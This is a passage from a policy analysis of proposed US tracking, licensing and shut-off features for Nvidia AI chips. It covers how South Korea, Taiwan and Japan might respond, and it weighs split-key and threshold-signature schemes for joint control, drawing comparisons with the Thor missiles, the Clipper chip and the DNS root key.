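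It is unclear which of these buyers must use Fleet Intelligence. The Korean news agency Newspim raised the question for Naver and for Samsung SDS, Samsung's computing-services company, in 심 (2026), *엔비디아, 해외 GPU 위치 추적 의무화*. The article described American export control as spreading from the sale of chips to their operation and management. 박 (2026), *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단*, describes a neocloud as a business that installs AI chips in data centres and supplies computing to companies. Naver, NHN and Samsung SDS would all fit that broad description, but Naver would not qualify if a neocloud is a company that mainly rents out accelerators. Hyundai's chips for its own cars and factories would probably be exempt under either definition.

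Nvidia is also tightening its commercial terms. *엔비디아, 네오클라우드 GPU 배분 기준 강화* (권, 2026) says unnamed people told the American publication The Information that Nvidia would set stricter conditions for supplying chips to neoclouds, and would claim the right to take chips back if construction of a data centre fell behind schedule. The reported purpose is to stop scarce chips sitting idle, and Nvidia could physically remove them without any control built into the chip. Still, a Korean neocloud would be negotiating about telemetry with a supplier that could also reclaim its hardware.

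The Korean government does not appear to have responded to the location requirement. The closest thing to an industry position comes from Bae Seong-jun, a Naver Cloud executive, who told a forum in Seoul in October that sovereignty over computing means having the authority to decide, not owning everything (최, 2026, *컴퓨팅 주권은 소유 아닌 의사결정권*). In this view, a country can use foreign accelerators and AI models as long as people at home decide where the data is, which security policies apply, and who may change the service's price, functions and operation.

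The definition is useful for comparing chip governance features, although Bae was not discussing them and readily admitted that South Korea depends on Nvidia. A location check leaves those decisions in Korea. Fleet Intelligence leaves most of them there but weakens Naver's control over where operating data goes. An operating licence would not meet the definition at all, because an outsider could stop the service whatever the Korean operator decided.

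Bae also had a commercial interest in what he recommended, though his points are reasonable. He argued that the state should support Korean cloud companies with more public contracts, because a country can buy chips and models but can't quickly buy experience in running a cloud. Foreign companies had 62.1% of the Korean market for rented computing infrastructure in 2021, the latest figure in his presentation. He warned against relying on neoclouds for national AI computing, since their debts and dependence on a few customers could become a problem for the country.

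Naver has other reasons to avoid a quarrel with Nvidia. In June the two companies announced plans to build and run very large AI data centres together and to find customers for them, including buyers of "sovereign" AI in Europe and the Middle East (한, 2026, *네이버-엔비디아, 초대형 AI 인프라 '동맹'*). Naver needs Nvidia's chips, but it would struggle to sell independence from American cloud companies if the chips reported to an American server or needed authorisation from one to run.

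Other Koreans have a broader worry that Korean industry could lose control of its manufacturing data through Nvidia's partnerships in robotics and automated factories, even though the partnerships will make it more competitive (김, 2026, *엔비디아, 韓 제조 데이터 노리나*). Fleet Intelligence does not collect manufacturing data, but Samsung might still dislike giving Nvidia a daily record of how heavily it uses its accelerators, because Samsung also sells Nvidia memory and manufactures chips for Nvidia's rivals.

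### A Korean dispute about foreign control

A dispute over South Korea's public-sector clouds more closely resembles the problem of keys and servers in America. The country's National Intelligence Service is revising the security rules for these clouds. The draft divides a cloud into a data plane, which stores and processes the data, and a control plane, which creates servers and manages accounts, permissions and network settings. According to *공공 클라우드 외산 문턱 낮아지나* (한, 2026), the data plane would have to stay in Korea on physically separate equipment, but the control plane could be abroad. The new system is due to start in the second half of 2027.

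Korean cloud companies have paid for separate public-sector systems at home, and they fear that foreign rivals will save money by using control planes already built overseas. They also have security concerns. If a fault begins in an overseas control plane, Korean investigators may not be able to examine that system as they would a Korean company's. A control plane can also hold information about a public body's accounts and infrastructure. One industry official said the important question is whether the government can secure the control it needs.

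An accelerator in Busan that needed licences from California would raise the same difficulty. The data and hardware would be in Korea, but someone abroad would control whether the hardware kept working. Companies that object to a foreign control plane could object to a foreign licence server for almost the same reasons, and could add that the server might stop the machine altogether. They have not done so publicly, and if they did, their wish to keep foreign competitors out would weaken their case.

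South Korea's intelligence service is proposing to let the control plane leave the country, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that security agencies will resist American control. The service may believe that encryption and logical separation, which keeps users apart through software instead of separate machines, are enough. It may also be responding to trade pressure, since the US government has complained for years that Korea's cloud certification keeps American companies out. In November 2025 the two governments issued a joint statement in which Seoul promised not to impose unnecessary barriers on American digital services, and a Korean ban on Nvidia's telemetry could look like such a barrier.

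South Korea has a better chance than Japan or Europe of replacing some Nvidia chips with its own. Two Korean companies, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, design data-centre accelerators for running AI models. Rebellions' latest chip uses Samsung's factories and memory, so South Korea supplies the design, fabrication and memory. Korean cloud companies have started to rent out domestic accelerators, and *국산 클라우드-NPU 연합 생태계 본궤도* (한, 2026) describes this as the commercial stage of a policy the government has pursued for several years. These chips are better suited to running trained models than to training large new ones, but that may be enough for a hospital or tax office that only needs to keep a model running.

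### The Samsung and SK Hynix permissions

South Korea has already seen an American export permission stop being permanent. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes memory chips in Wuxi and Dalian. All three plants need American equipment and parts. In October 2023 BIS gave the companies standing permission to send these to the plants without a licence for each shipment.

On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the permission at the end of the year. It intended to license supplies that kept the existing plants running, but not supplies for expanding or upgrading them. BIS expected the change to add about 1,000 licence applications a year. TSMC lost a similar permission for its plant in Nanjing.

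By industry estimates, Samsung's Xi'an plant made more than a third of its flash memory, and SK Hynix's Wuxi plant made around 40% of its working memory. BIS called the permissions a loophole and said they put American manufacturers at a disadvantage, but it did not accuse either company of breaking the rules.

Seoul's public response was mild. The trade ministry said it had stressed to the Commerce Department how much the plants mattered to global supply, and would keep consulting to limit the effect on Korean companies. The plants kept running, and by the end of December Washington had given Samsung and SK Hynix approval to supply them throughout 2026, though the companies' permission now had an expiry date.

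The equipment in Xi'an would keep running after the permission ran out until it needed American parts, much as an H100 in Seoul would run without Nvidia's support. If the equipment had also required operating licences, the companies would have had much less time to negotiate. The case is good evidence that Washington may shorten an ally's permission for reasons that have little to do with the ally's conduct, but not that it would disable a Korean data centre.

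Seoul's silence on chip features may not mean that it has no objections. Quiet lobbying won a year of supplies, which a public attack on BIS might not have done. Korean officials who disliked Nvidia's new requirement would therefore have good reason to lobby quietly again, in which case nobody outside the two governments would hear the objection.

### Taiwan

If AI chips needed US permission to run, Taiwan would have to get that permission to use chips made in its own factories. TSMC manufactured more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS, and Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn assemble most of the servers that hold Nvidia's accelerators. Taiwan also buys AI chips. In May 2025 Nvidia and Foxconn announced a supercomputer there with 10,000 Blackwell accelerators. The government's science council would help make it available to researchers and companies,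 and TSMC also planned to use it.

Since 2024, TSMC has relied on Nvidia accelerators and software to calculate the patterns on photomasks, the plates that carry a circuit's design in lithography. Anyone who disabled those accelerators would therefore risk delaying Nvidia's next chips, which TSMC makes. A Taiwanese university or ministry does not have this protection.

TSMC gains less power from helping to install keys in accelerators than one might expect. Most Nvidia chips probably receive their identity keys in Taiwan, since TSMC packages the chips there and Taiwanese companies test them. But the secret key that signs firmware doesn't have to enter the factory, because the chip needs only the matching public key.

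A dishonest manufacturer might try to copy identity keys or alter the circuits. Nvidia has not fully explained where the keys are generated or how it protects them on the production line, so it is unclear whether a manufacturer could copy them. Either act would ruin TSMC, whose customers include competing chip designers that trust it with their designs, so the Taiwanese government could not use TSMC's access to the chips without destroying the business it wanted to protect.

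TSMC holds the layout data for the circuits it prints, which a laboratory would need to check sampled chips for backdoors. TSMC's duty of confidentiality to Nvidia would prevent it from giving the data to a Japanese or German agency, and a layout alone doesn't show what a circuit is for. With Nvidia's consent, however, TSMC could help an inspector confirm that a sampled chip matched the approved design.

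Taiwan has few data-centre accelerators of its own. MediaTek and several smaller companies design advanced chips, often for American customers, and the government has a ten-year programme worth about NT$300 billion to support chip design and applications. This work builds on Taiwan's role as a supplier but doesn't yet give its ministries a substitute for Nvidia's chips.

Taiwan may also have an interest in better tracking. CSIS repeats an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Fleet Intelligence would not have detected them, because they were made to a customer's design and were not Nvidia accelerators. But the affair exposed TSMC to an American investigation, so the company might welcome a system that showed where controlled chips had gone.

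No Taiwanese official appears to have objected to such a system, though officials have objected to other American plans for the chip industry. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed in September 2025 that half of the chips America needs be made in America and half in Taiwan, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said her negotiators had never agreed to this and would not. In a trade agreement the following January, Taiwan still promised large new investments in the United States.

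### The ASML and TSMC shut-off

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan, ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography systems, if China invaded. Each machine costs roughly €200 million. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, American officials had asked Dutch and Taiwanese officials what would happen to the machines in an invasion. ASML assured the Dutch government that it could shut them off remotely. The companies declined to comment.

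This remote shut-off could help defend Taiwan, because an invader that expected to capture working factories would have one more reason to attack. In 2022 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told CNN that nobody could control TSMC by force, because its factories needed a constant connection with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. A remote shut-off would make his warning more credible and stop the factories sooner.

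The same reasoning could apply to AI chips. If Chinese forces seized the 10,000-chip supercomputer that Foxconn and Nvidia announced, Taiwan would want the chips to stop working. Taiwan might therefore want a disablement feature more than Germany or Japan does, if it had a say in when to use it.

Bloomberg did not report who may order the lithography machines shut off or whether Taipei must agree. Taipei, The Hague and Washington would probably all want the machines disabled in an invasion, but not in a trade dispute, when the same switch would threaten Taiwan's largest company. ASML's commercial interest and the worldwide chip shortage that would follow make a shut-off in a trade dispute very unlikely, but neither gives Taiwan a veto.

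Taiwanese officials have publicly addressed a cruder version of this problem. In May 2023, US congressman Seth Moulton mentioned the idea of telling China that the United States would blow up TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. He later said he had been describing a debate, not proposing a policy. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, replied that the armed forces would not tolerate anyone else destroying Taiwan's facilities. Chiu was talking about physical destruction, but the principle that the host should decide would also apply to a remote command.

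The technical design matters because an attacker would probably cut Taiwan's undersea cables, and a shut-off that needs a command from abroad might then fail. An operating licence would eventually stop captured chips even with every cable cut, but during a blockade it could also stop chips that Taiwan was using to defend itself.

In February 2023, ships cut both undersea cables to Matsu, a group of Taiwanese islands near the Chinese coast, and repairs took about 50 days. If AI chips on the islands had needed a new licence every 30 days and Matsu had had no other connection, all of them would have stopped working well before the repairs were finished. Matsu still had a slow microwave link that could have carried new licences, but China would try to jam such links in a war. Taiwan would need either a large local stock of licences, which an invader might capture, or the ability to issue its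 own.

### Why Asian governments object less than European ones

Washington's treatment of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan explains only a small part of the difference. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put all three in its most favoured tier, along with Germany and France, but would have capped chip sales to Poland, Portugal and several other EU countries. The three therefore had less to object to than the EU, two of whose commissioners issued a joint statement of concern on the day the rule was announced.

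Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also have more to lose, because they rely on the United States for their security. It keeps about 54,000 troops in Japan and 28,500 in South Korea, where an American general would command the combined forces in a war. Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States and depends on it for most of its weapons. None of the three has nuclear weapons, and all face a threat from China, as Japan and South Korea also do from North Korea.

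Europe also relies on American forces, and hosts more of them in total. But Britain and France have their own nuclear weapons, and the European Commission can argue with Washington about technology on behalf of 27 countries without being responsible for any country's defence. A Japanese or Taiwanese minister who objects to American telemetry may soon have to ask the same administration for missiles. This is an inference about motives, though Poland and the Baltic states seem to behave similarly for similar reasons.

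| | Main strength in the supply chain | Domestic accelerators | Closest objection on record | Likely main objection (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Materials and chipmaking equipment | Preferred Networks; Rapidus plans to manufacture from 2027 | Insistence on freedom to modify its next fighter | A foreign server could interrupt essential services |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Rebellions and FuriosaAI, already in commercial use | Cloud companies' complaints about overseas control planes | Operators would lose the final decision |
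| Taiwan | Fabrication and packaging | Few for data centres | Refusal to let others destroy its facilities | It needs a say in any shut-off, especially in a blockade |
| EU | Lithography | Several designs, mostly for running models | Leaders' statements on the June 2026 Anthropic order | Foreign jurisdiction over data and continuity |

American companies may overstate how much allied opinion has shifted. The Information Technology Industry Council, the trade body that has warned against chip tracking, writes in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that allies increasingly express what it calls unfounded concerns about American technology. Its examples are countries that replace American software with open-source alternatives or ban some American programs from government use. These examples fit parts of Europe much better than Japan, where American companies dominate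 Government Cloud. The council names no Asian government that has complained about tracking.

Governments that depend on the United States sometimes object to its demands anyway. During tariff talks in July 2025, Japan's prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, said on television that if Americans thought Japan must do as they said because it relied on them, Japan should work to rely on them less in security, energy and food. An operating licence for AI chips would give Washington the kind of leverage over Japan that Ishiba resented. But he was talking about tariffs, which had already hit Japanese carmakers, while no licence yet threatens a Japanese data centre.

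An objection based on cybersecurity would be easier for an ally to make. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location features could introduce flaws that endanger allied countries as well as the United States. Japan or South Korea could make the same argument without suggesting that the United States would ever mistreat them. The argument is weaker against a simple timed reply than against a licence server, and better engineering might answer it without resolving the question of control.

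Access to scarce chips gives allies another reason for restraint. *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026) reports that when Nvidia announced its new checks, it said it had always supported "first and best access" to leading American chips for customers in the United States and allied countries. A country waiting for most of 260,000 accelerators will think carefully before it calls their monitoring software a threat, but once the chips arrived, it would have far more to lose if they were disabled.

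These governments' silence is weak evidence of consent, because Nvidia's requirement is new and no Asian ally has yet had to obtain an operating licence. Even a government that strongly disliked the idea might wait to see what Congress passes.

### What the supply chain gives them to bargain with

CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* observed in 2025 that the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan control key chokepoints in AI chip production, which limits what the United States can achieve alone. The paper was about export controls on China, but a country whose help Washington needs with those controls can ask for something in return, including limits on what American chips do inside its data centres.

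TSMC could not keep making advanced accelerators for long without Japanese materials and machines, though these are less well known than its own factories. Japanese companies supply around 90% of the world's photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that transfer a pattern to a chip. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all of the machines that apply and develop these chemicals for extreme-ultraviolet lithography. Lasertec is the only major supplier of machines that use extreme-ultraviolet light to inspect the masks.

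The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung made roughly four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and the American company Micron made most of the rest. If both Korean companies stopped deliveries and Micron could not quickly expand, AI accelerator production would eventually fall by up to 80%.

A South Korean embargo on memory would be an enormous threat, but it would take effect slowly. Suppose Nvidia and its suppliers had eight weeks of memory in stock. If the United States stopped renewing 30-day operating licences for accelerators in South Korea, and Seoul responded with an embargo the same day, the last of those accelerators would stop working nearly four weeks before the shortage reached Nvidia's production.

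The embargo would also hurt South Korea badly. Semiconductors made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025, and SK Hynix sells most of its output to American customers. A government might accept that loss in a crisis that threatened the country's survival, but the US government would know that an embargo was far out of proportion to a dispute over one laboratory's licences.

In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export controls on three materials that South Korean chipmakers needed, including photoresists and hydrogen fluoride. Korean production did not collapse. Companies found other suppliers, the Korean government paid for domestic alternatives, and Japanese manufacturers of hydrogen fluoride lost sales. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. In September 2025, Taiwan announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute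 over the status of its representative office there, and suspended them two days later.

Both cases involved much weaker opponents than the United States, which has its own chokepoints in the chip supply chain. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all use equipment from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and most advanced chip designers use software from Synopsys or Cadence, which are also American. An ally that cut off memory or photoresists could lose the tools it needed to make them or the customers that bought them.

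Supply-chain leverage is more useful for shaping a chip before it goes on sale than for responding if it is later shut off. Nvidia works with SK Hynix and TSMC on memory, packaging and fabrication long before it delivers a new accelerator. A feature that needs extra circuits or a tamper-proof enclosure has to go through companies in Taiwan and South Korea. Their governments could demand an explanation of the feature, and perhaps a version without it, while Nvidia still needed their cooperation. They would have much less warning of a restriction added through firmware.

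A memory supplier could, for example, require in its contract with Nvidia that accelerators for Korean public bodies work without operating licences. Nvidia might agree, since it opposed kill switches itself. But it could not promise that Congress or BIS would never require them, so Seoul would still need an agreement with Washington. In exchange, Seoul could offer stricter checks on Korean resellers, which would help BIS fight the smuggling that the features are supposed to stop.

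Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have a stronger case if they objected together, because Washington can more easily replace one supplier than several, but they have seldom acted together. Japan and South Korea were restricting each other's chip industry as recently as 2023, Taiwan has no formal diplomatic relations with either, and companies from all three compete for the same American orders.

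South Korea and Taiwan may also lose leverage. TSMC produced its first Blackwell wafer for Nvidia in Arizona in October 2025, Micron is building memory factories in Idaho and New York, and SK Hynix is building a packaging plant in Indiana. American factories will still need Japanese chemicals and Dutch lithography machines, but each production step that moves to the United States leaves South Korea or Taiwan with less to withhold in negotiations over later generations of chips.

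## Jointly held and split keys

Allies could use their bargaining power to ask for a share of the keys instead of promises about how Washington will use them. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to divide a secret so that no single holder can use it. A chip built on this principle would accept a command only if several governments had signed it, so a US president could not issue one alone. The proposals come from researchers, and no allied government seems to have publicly asked for a share of a chip's keys.

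### How to split a key

The older technique is secret sharing, which the cryptographers Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently. To see how Shamir's version works, suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Each holder gets one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line through their points, follow it back to *x* = 0 and read off the 7. One holder alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line through a single point can cross the *y*-axis anywhere.

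If three holders must cooperate, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, if *m* holders must cooperate, the dealer uses a curve whose highest power of *x* is *m* − 1. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, so that *m* − 1 holders together can't rule out any possible secret.

Secret sharing protects a key better in storage than in use. To sign anything, the holders must bring their shares together, and whoever controls the computer that combines them then has the whole key. Whoever split the key also had all of it at the start. If Nvidia generated a key in California and sent a share to each of five governments, the governments would have to trust that Nvidia had kept no copy.

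A threshold signature avoids both problems. The holders create the key jointly, each contributing random numbers, so the complete key never exists in one place. To sign a file, each holder uses its share to compute a partial signature, and anyone can combine *m* of these into one ordinary signature. The chip checks the result against a single public key, as it would check a signature from one company. Some cryptocurrency companies already protect customers' money this way.

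Alternatively, the chip could store every holder's public key and count separate signatures. This takes more logic in the chip, but it leaves proof of who signed. A threshold signature normally looks the same whichever holders took part. If chips in South Korea were shut down, its government would want to know which governments had agreed to it.

### Who can act and who can block

If *m* of *n* holders must sign, any *n* − *m* + 1 of them can block the signature by refusing, because that leaves only *m* − 1 to sign. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three holders can sign or block, while under a 5-of-5 rule any single holder can block.

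Sharing a key that disables chips protects allies, because the chips keep running unless enough holders act. If five governments share the key and a stop order needs all their signatures, any one of them can block it. Sharing a key that renews operating licences has the opposite effect, because the chips stop unless enough holders act. Requiring all five signatures for renewal lets any one government shut the chips down by doing nothing, which adds four potential sources of a shut-off compared with a key held by one government.

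### An example with five holders

Suppose that the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan hold one share each. If each signs independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least *m* of the *n* holders sign is:

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *m* to *k* = *n*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* holders out of *n*.

In a hypothetical example, all five key holders would approve a proper order, such as one to disable stolen chips, but each is available to sign only 95% of the time. The order would succeed 99.9% of the time under a 3-of-5 rule, but only 77% of the time under a 5-of-5 rule. For an improper order, such as one to disable a ministry's chips over a tax dispute, each holder would have a 10% chance of approving. That order would succeed 10% of the time with a single holder, 0.9% of the time under a 3-of-5 rule, and 0.001% of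 the time under a 5-of-5 rule.

The figures that favor a 3-of-5 rule for disablement average over orders from any source, whereas allies worry most about an order that Washington has already decided to give. If the United States is certain to sign and the target is certain to refuse, two of the other three holders must agree, and the chance of that is 2.8%. This is far better than American control alone, under which the order always succeeds, but only a 5-of-5 rule lets the target block the order by refusing to sign.

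Suppose each key holder has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing an operating licence to a law-abiding owner and a 10% chance of wrongly approving one for a smuggled chip.

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals that block renewal | Chance that a law-abiding owner is cut off | Chance that a smuggled chip gets a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
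| 4 of 5 | 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 41% | 0.001% |

Allies would prefer a rule near the top of the table, and American enforcement officials would prefer one near the bottom. The 3-of-5 rule serves both groups fairly well, but its chance of a wrongful cut-off rises from 0.9% to about 5% if the US government has already decided to refuse.

### Why the holders would not decide independently

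All these calculations assume that the holders decide independently. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their security, and all the allies would often rely on the same American intelligence about a suspected smuggler.

Suppose each holder still approves 10% of improper orders on average, but one improper order in ten comes with a convincing but false intelligence report. Each holder approves those orders 70% of the time and other improper orders about 3% of the time. The 3-of-5 rule then lets through 8.4% of improper orders instead of 0.9%, which is hardly better than the 10% a single holder would approve. The 5-of-5 rule lets through 1.7% instead of 0.001%.

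Availability has the same problem. A war over Taiwan could cut off Taiwan, Japan and South Korea at once, leaving two key holders when a 3-of-5 rule needs three. If that rule governed licence renewals, chips in Germany would stop working as their licences expired. A flaw in one brand of key-storage device could have a similar effect if several governments used that brand.

Switzerland or India would bring more independence than another close American ally, but Washington would probably trust them less with decisions about smuggled chips.

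### What researchers have proposed

The idea of joint control over computing predates most of the proposals for AI chips. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes "shareable execution control", which in its simplest form is a computer that runs a program only after several people have entered their passwords. In the paper's example, two research institutes that worry about each other's risk-taking give each other some control over how they use a new AI technology.

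*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies the idea to large AI training runs, with digital "votes" and "vetoes" over how much computing power a developer may use. It calls the proposal speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes letting members of a Secure Chips Agreement require such a feature in advanced chips, and compares the feature to "distributing a veto".

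If the United States and France each held a veto over starting training runs, each could block runs at the other's laboratories. Allies might find that fair, but an American president would be very unlikely to accept it.

The most detailed proposals concern flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, the 2025 design with a rule-enforcing processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), which described an early version, expressed hope for "genuinely multilateral control" of advanced AI. In the later design, Petrie and colleagues leave open who sets the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. An operating licence might need signatures from any one, a majority or all of a set of governments. The chips could also rely on landmark servers run by several states, so that no single state could disable the chips by manipulating its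 own servers.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a basic procedure for changing the rules:

1. During assembly, the factory installs the public keys of a few "approvers", probably major states or groups of states.
2. Every approver must sign each firmware update that changes the rules.
3. Each update expires after a set time, such as three months, and the chip then locks or falls back to a more restrictive set of permitted computations.
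4. If the approvers can't agree on the next update, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

This procedure separates changing the rules from keeping the chips running. In the five-holder example, any one holder could veto a new restriction, but stopping the chips by refusing an extension would take three. Without the fourth step, an approver that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could disable everyone else's chips by refusing every update.

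Aarne and Petrie also consider letting a single approver extend the current rules. That would protect allies better against a cut-off, but an approver could agree publicly to a stricter rule and then secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. They suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so it can't sign two conflicting versions, but leave the details to further research.

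Their main alternative is voting, in which states might have different numbers of votes. A majority could then approve a rule that slows a type of chip used mainly in one country. They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block such a rule, and give the necessary number as *n* − *k*, where *k* of the *n* votes are needed to pass it. The correct number is *n* − *k* + 1. For example, if three of five votes are needed, two refusals still leave enough votes to pass the rule.

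Aarne and Petrie suggest that an operating licence could require a signature from any one of several major states, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. They also describe a licence issued by the government of the place where the chip is supposed to be. Japan, for example, would license chips in Japan and could stop renewing the licence of one that had disappeared. This would suit allies very well, but the United States would have to rely on Japan to notice the disappearance and act on it.

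Aarne and Petrie are mainly concerned with agreements between rival powers, so these arrangements weren't designed primarily for American allies, and China could be one of the approvers. Taiwan or South Korea might not count as a major state and might have to share one approver's seat with other countries.

The companion paper on engineering, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), includes code for an approval check that uses the counting method rather than a threshold signature. The code computes a fingerprint of the new firmware, ignores unknown and duplicate signers, and accepts the update once it has counted *k* valid signatures. Important updates could need more signatures than small adjustments within an agreed range.

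An update could also change who may sign future updates and how many must sign. This would help if a government lost its key or left the agreement. But if three of five holders could approve such a change, they could also remove Taiwan as a signer. Threshold signatures have a similar weakness, because any *m* holders can reconstruct the key and give new shares to anyone they choose.

The engineering paper also proposes licences that specify a minimum firmware version. A chip with older firmware would stop working unless its owner updated it. Governments that jointly controlled licences could therefore force an owner to install firmware that the owner had good reason to refuse.

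In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes a chip design with thousands of small security blocks. The design puts the public key for licences permanently into the chip's circuits, where no firmware update can replace it. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the signing key, so that a thief who broke into one of them couldn't issue licences.

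If the holders lost a permanent key, the chips could never get another licence. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places. Under an *m*-of-*n* threshold scheme, permanently losing *n* − *m* + 1 shares would have the same effect. With a 3-of-5 rule, for example, losing three shares could permanently disable every chip that relied on the rule.

Petrie's design would also prevent allies from stockpiling licences. Each block generates a random number, and a licence works only for that number, so nobody can sign licences years ahead. The remaining allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so after a blackout, a data centre in Busan would need new signatures to restart, even if its previous licences had weeks left.

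Proposals of this kind focus much more on whether a switch works than on who should control it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include kill switches and three include firmware-based licences, but the comparison covers technical feasibility, not disputes over sovereignty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a "national regulator or treaty body" issue licences, but for an ally, a regulator in Washington would be very different from a treaty body in which it had a vote.

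No one has built a prototype of joint cryptographic control over training runs. Ansari lists basic open questions, including who chooses the signatories, how they manage their keys and what happens when one doesn't respond. The difficulty lies mostly in the chips and the politics, because threshold signatures are an established technology.

### Missiles, telephones and internet addresses

Between 1959 and 1963, Britain and the United States shared control of 60 American Thor missiles with nuclear warheads, which were based in Britain. Launching one with an armed warhead took two keys, one held by a Royal Air Force officer and the other by an American officer. A 1958 agreement made any launch a joint decision of the two governments.

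Launching a missile required approval from both governments (a 2-of-2 rule), so either could block it. This worked in Britain's favour because a missile does nothing until someone launches it. For an accelerator, the equivalent would be a stop order that needed both governments' signatures, so that either could block a shutdown. If a licence renewal needed both signatures, either government could shut down a British data centre by refusing to sign.

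The Thor arrangement also gave the host a veto. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three other governments could disable chips in Germany over the EU's objection. To give the host the veto Britain had, the rule would have to require the host's signature on every stop order, plus as many others as the holders agreed.

A split key achieves little when its holders answer to the same authority, as they did with the Clipper chip, the US government's 1993 design for encrypting telephone calls. Each chip had its own 80-bit key, and the government kept a copy in two halves so that it could decrypt calls when legally authorized. The split used 2-of-2 secret sharing, in which either half alone revealed nothing about the key. If the key began 1011 and the random first half began 0110, the second half would begin 1101, with a 1 wherever the key and the first half differed.

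In 1994 the government chose the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department, and an office of the Treasury Department to keep the key halves. Both answered to the president, so a foreign customer had some protection against a dishonest clerk in one agency but none against a decision by the US government. Splitting a key between Commerce and Treasury would likewise not help an ally that feared a cut-off, especially since Commerce also contains BIS.

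Splitting the keys did not fix weaknesses elsewhere in Clipper. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge the data field that investigators used to identify the key they needed. The field had only a 16-bit checksum, so a user needed about 65,000 tries on average to find a forgery that the receiving chip would accept. The call would stay encrypted, and investigators could not decrypt it with the key halves held by the two agencies.

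The root key for the internet's address system is a better example of a key whose holders don't all work for one government. Computers check that internet addresses are genuine using a chain of digital signatures that starts with this key. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, keeps the key in secure devices at two American sites. About four times a year, staff and outside volunteers from several countries follow a published script to sign the keys for the coming months, in a ceremony broadcast online. Each site has seven volunteers with credentials for the devices, and at least three must take part. Another group holds seven shares for an emergency backup, and five are needed to recover it.

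The signatures expire, so a long failure to hold ceremonies would disrupt address checks around the world, much as a failure to renew licences would stop chips. In February 2020, ICANN postponed a ceremony for several days because a safe wouldn't open, but the existing signatures were still valid. Two months later, when the pandemic prevented travel, volunteers sent in the keys that open their safe-deposit boxes and watched by video while staff held the ceremony. The participants signed nine months' worth of keys instead of the usual three.

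An ally could copy the public ceremonies, the foreign participants and the long validity. But the volunteers have less power than they appear to, because both sites and ICANN itself are under US jurisdiction. In 2020 they could take part only by giving ICANN's staff the means to open their boxes. If the Japanese government wanted real control, it would have to keep its share of the key in Japan, on equipment its own officials operated.

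### Ways around a shared key

Whoever controls Nvidia's firmware key could still bypass a shared licence key, even if the five governments had generated it securely. If licensing were added to current chips through a firmware update, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers possible, a later update could make the chips require one government's signature instead of three.

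To prevent this, the chip could require two signatures on firmware, one from Nvidia and a joint one from the governments. Nvidia would still write the firmware, but it couldn't change the approval rule on its own. The part of the chip that checks both signatures would have to be permanent, or an update could remove the second check. Chips already in data centres may not allow such a change.

Joint signatures also help only if the governments understand what they are signing. An official in Seoul who approves a firmware file without seeing its source code hasn't really checked it. Even full access to the code wouldn't reveal a circuit hidden in the chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a security processor to the same specification. Every chip would contain both processors and lock if their outputs differed. Either bloc could then prevent the use of a backdoor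 in the other's processor. But a secret shut-off in one processor might still work, because it could lock the chip by producing a different output.

They also recommend joint supervision of the factories and extensive testing of about one finished device in a thousand. If an attacker altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Allies that already make the chips and memory could contribute inspectors more easily than most other countries.

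A company can also impose conditions without a key. For example, Nvidia can enforce its Fleet Intelligence requirement by refusing future sales. Five governments could share every signing key in the chip and still have no say over this requirement, unless they also negotiated limits on Nvidia's contracts.

### Pressure, patches and deadlock

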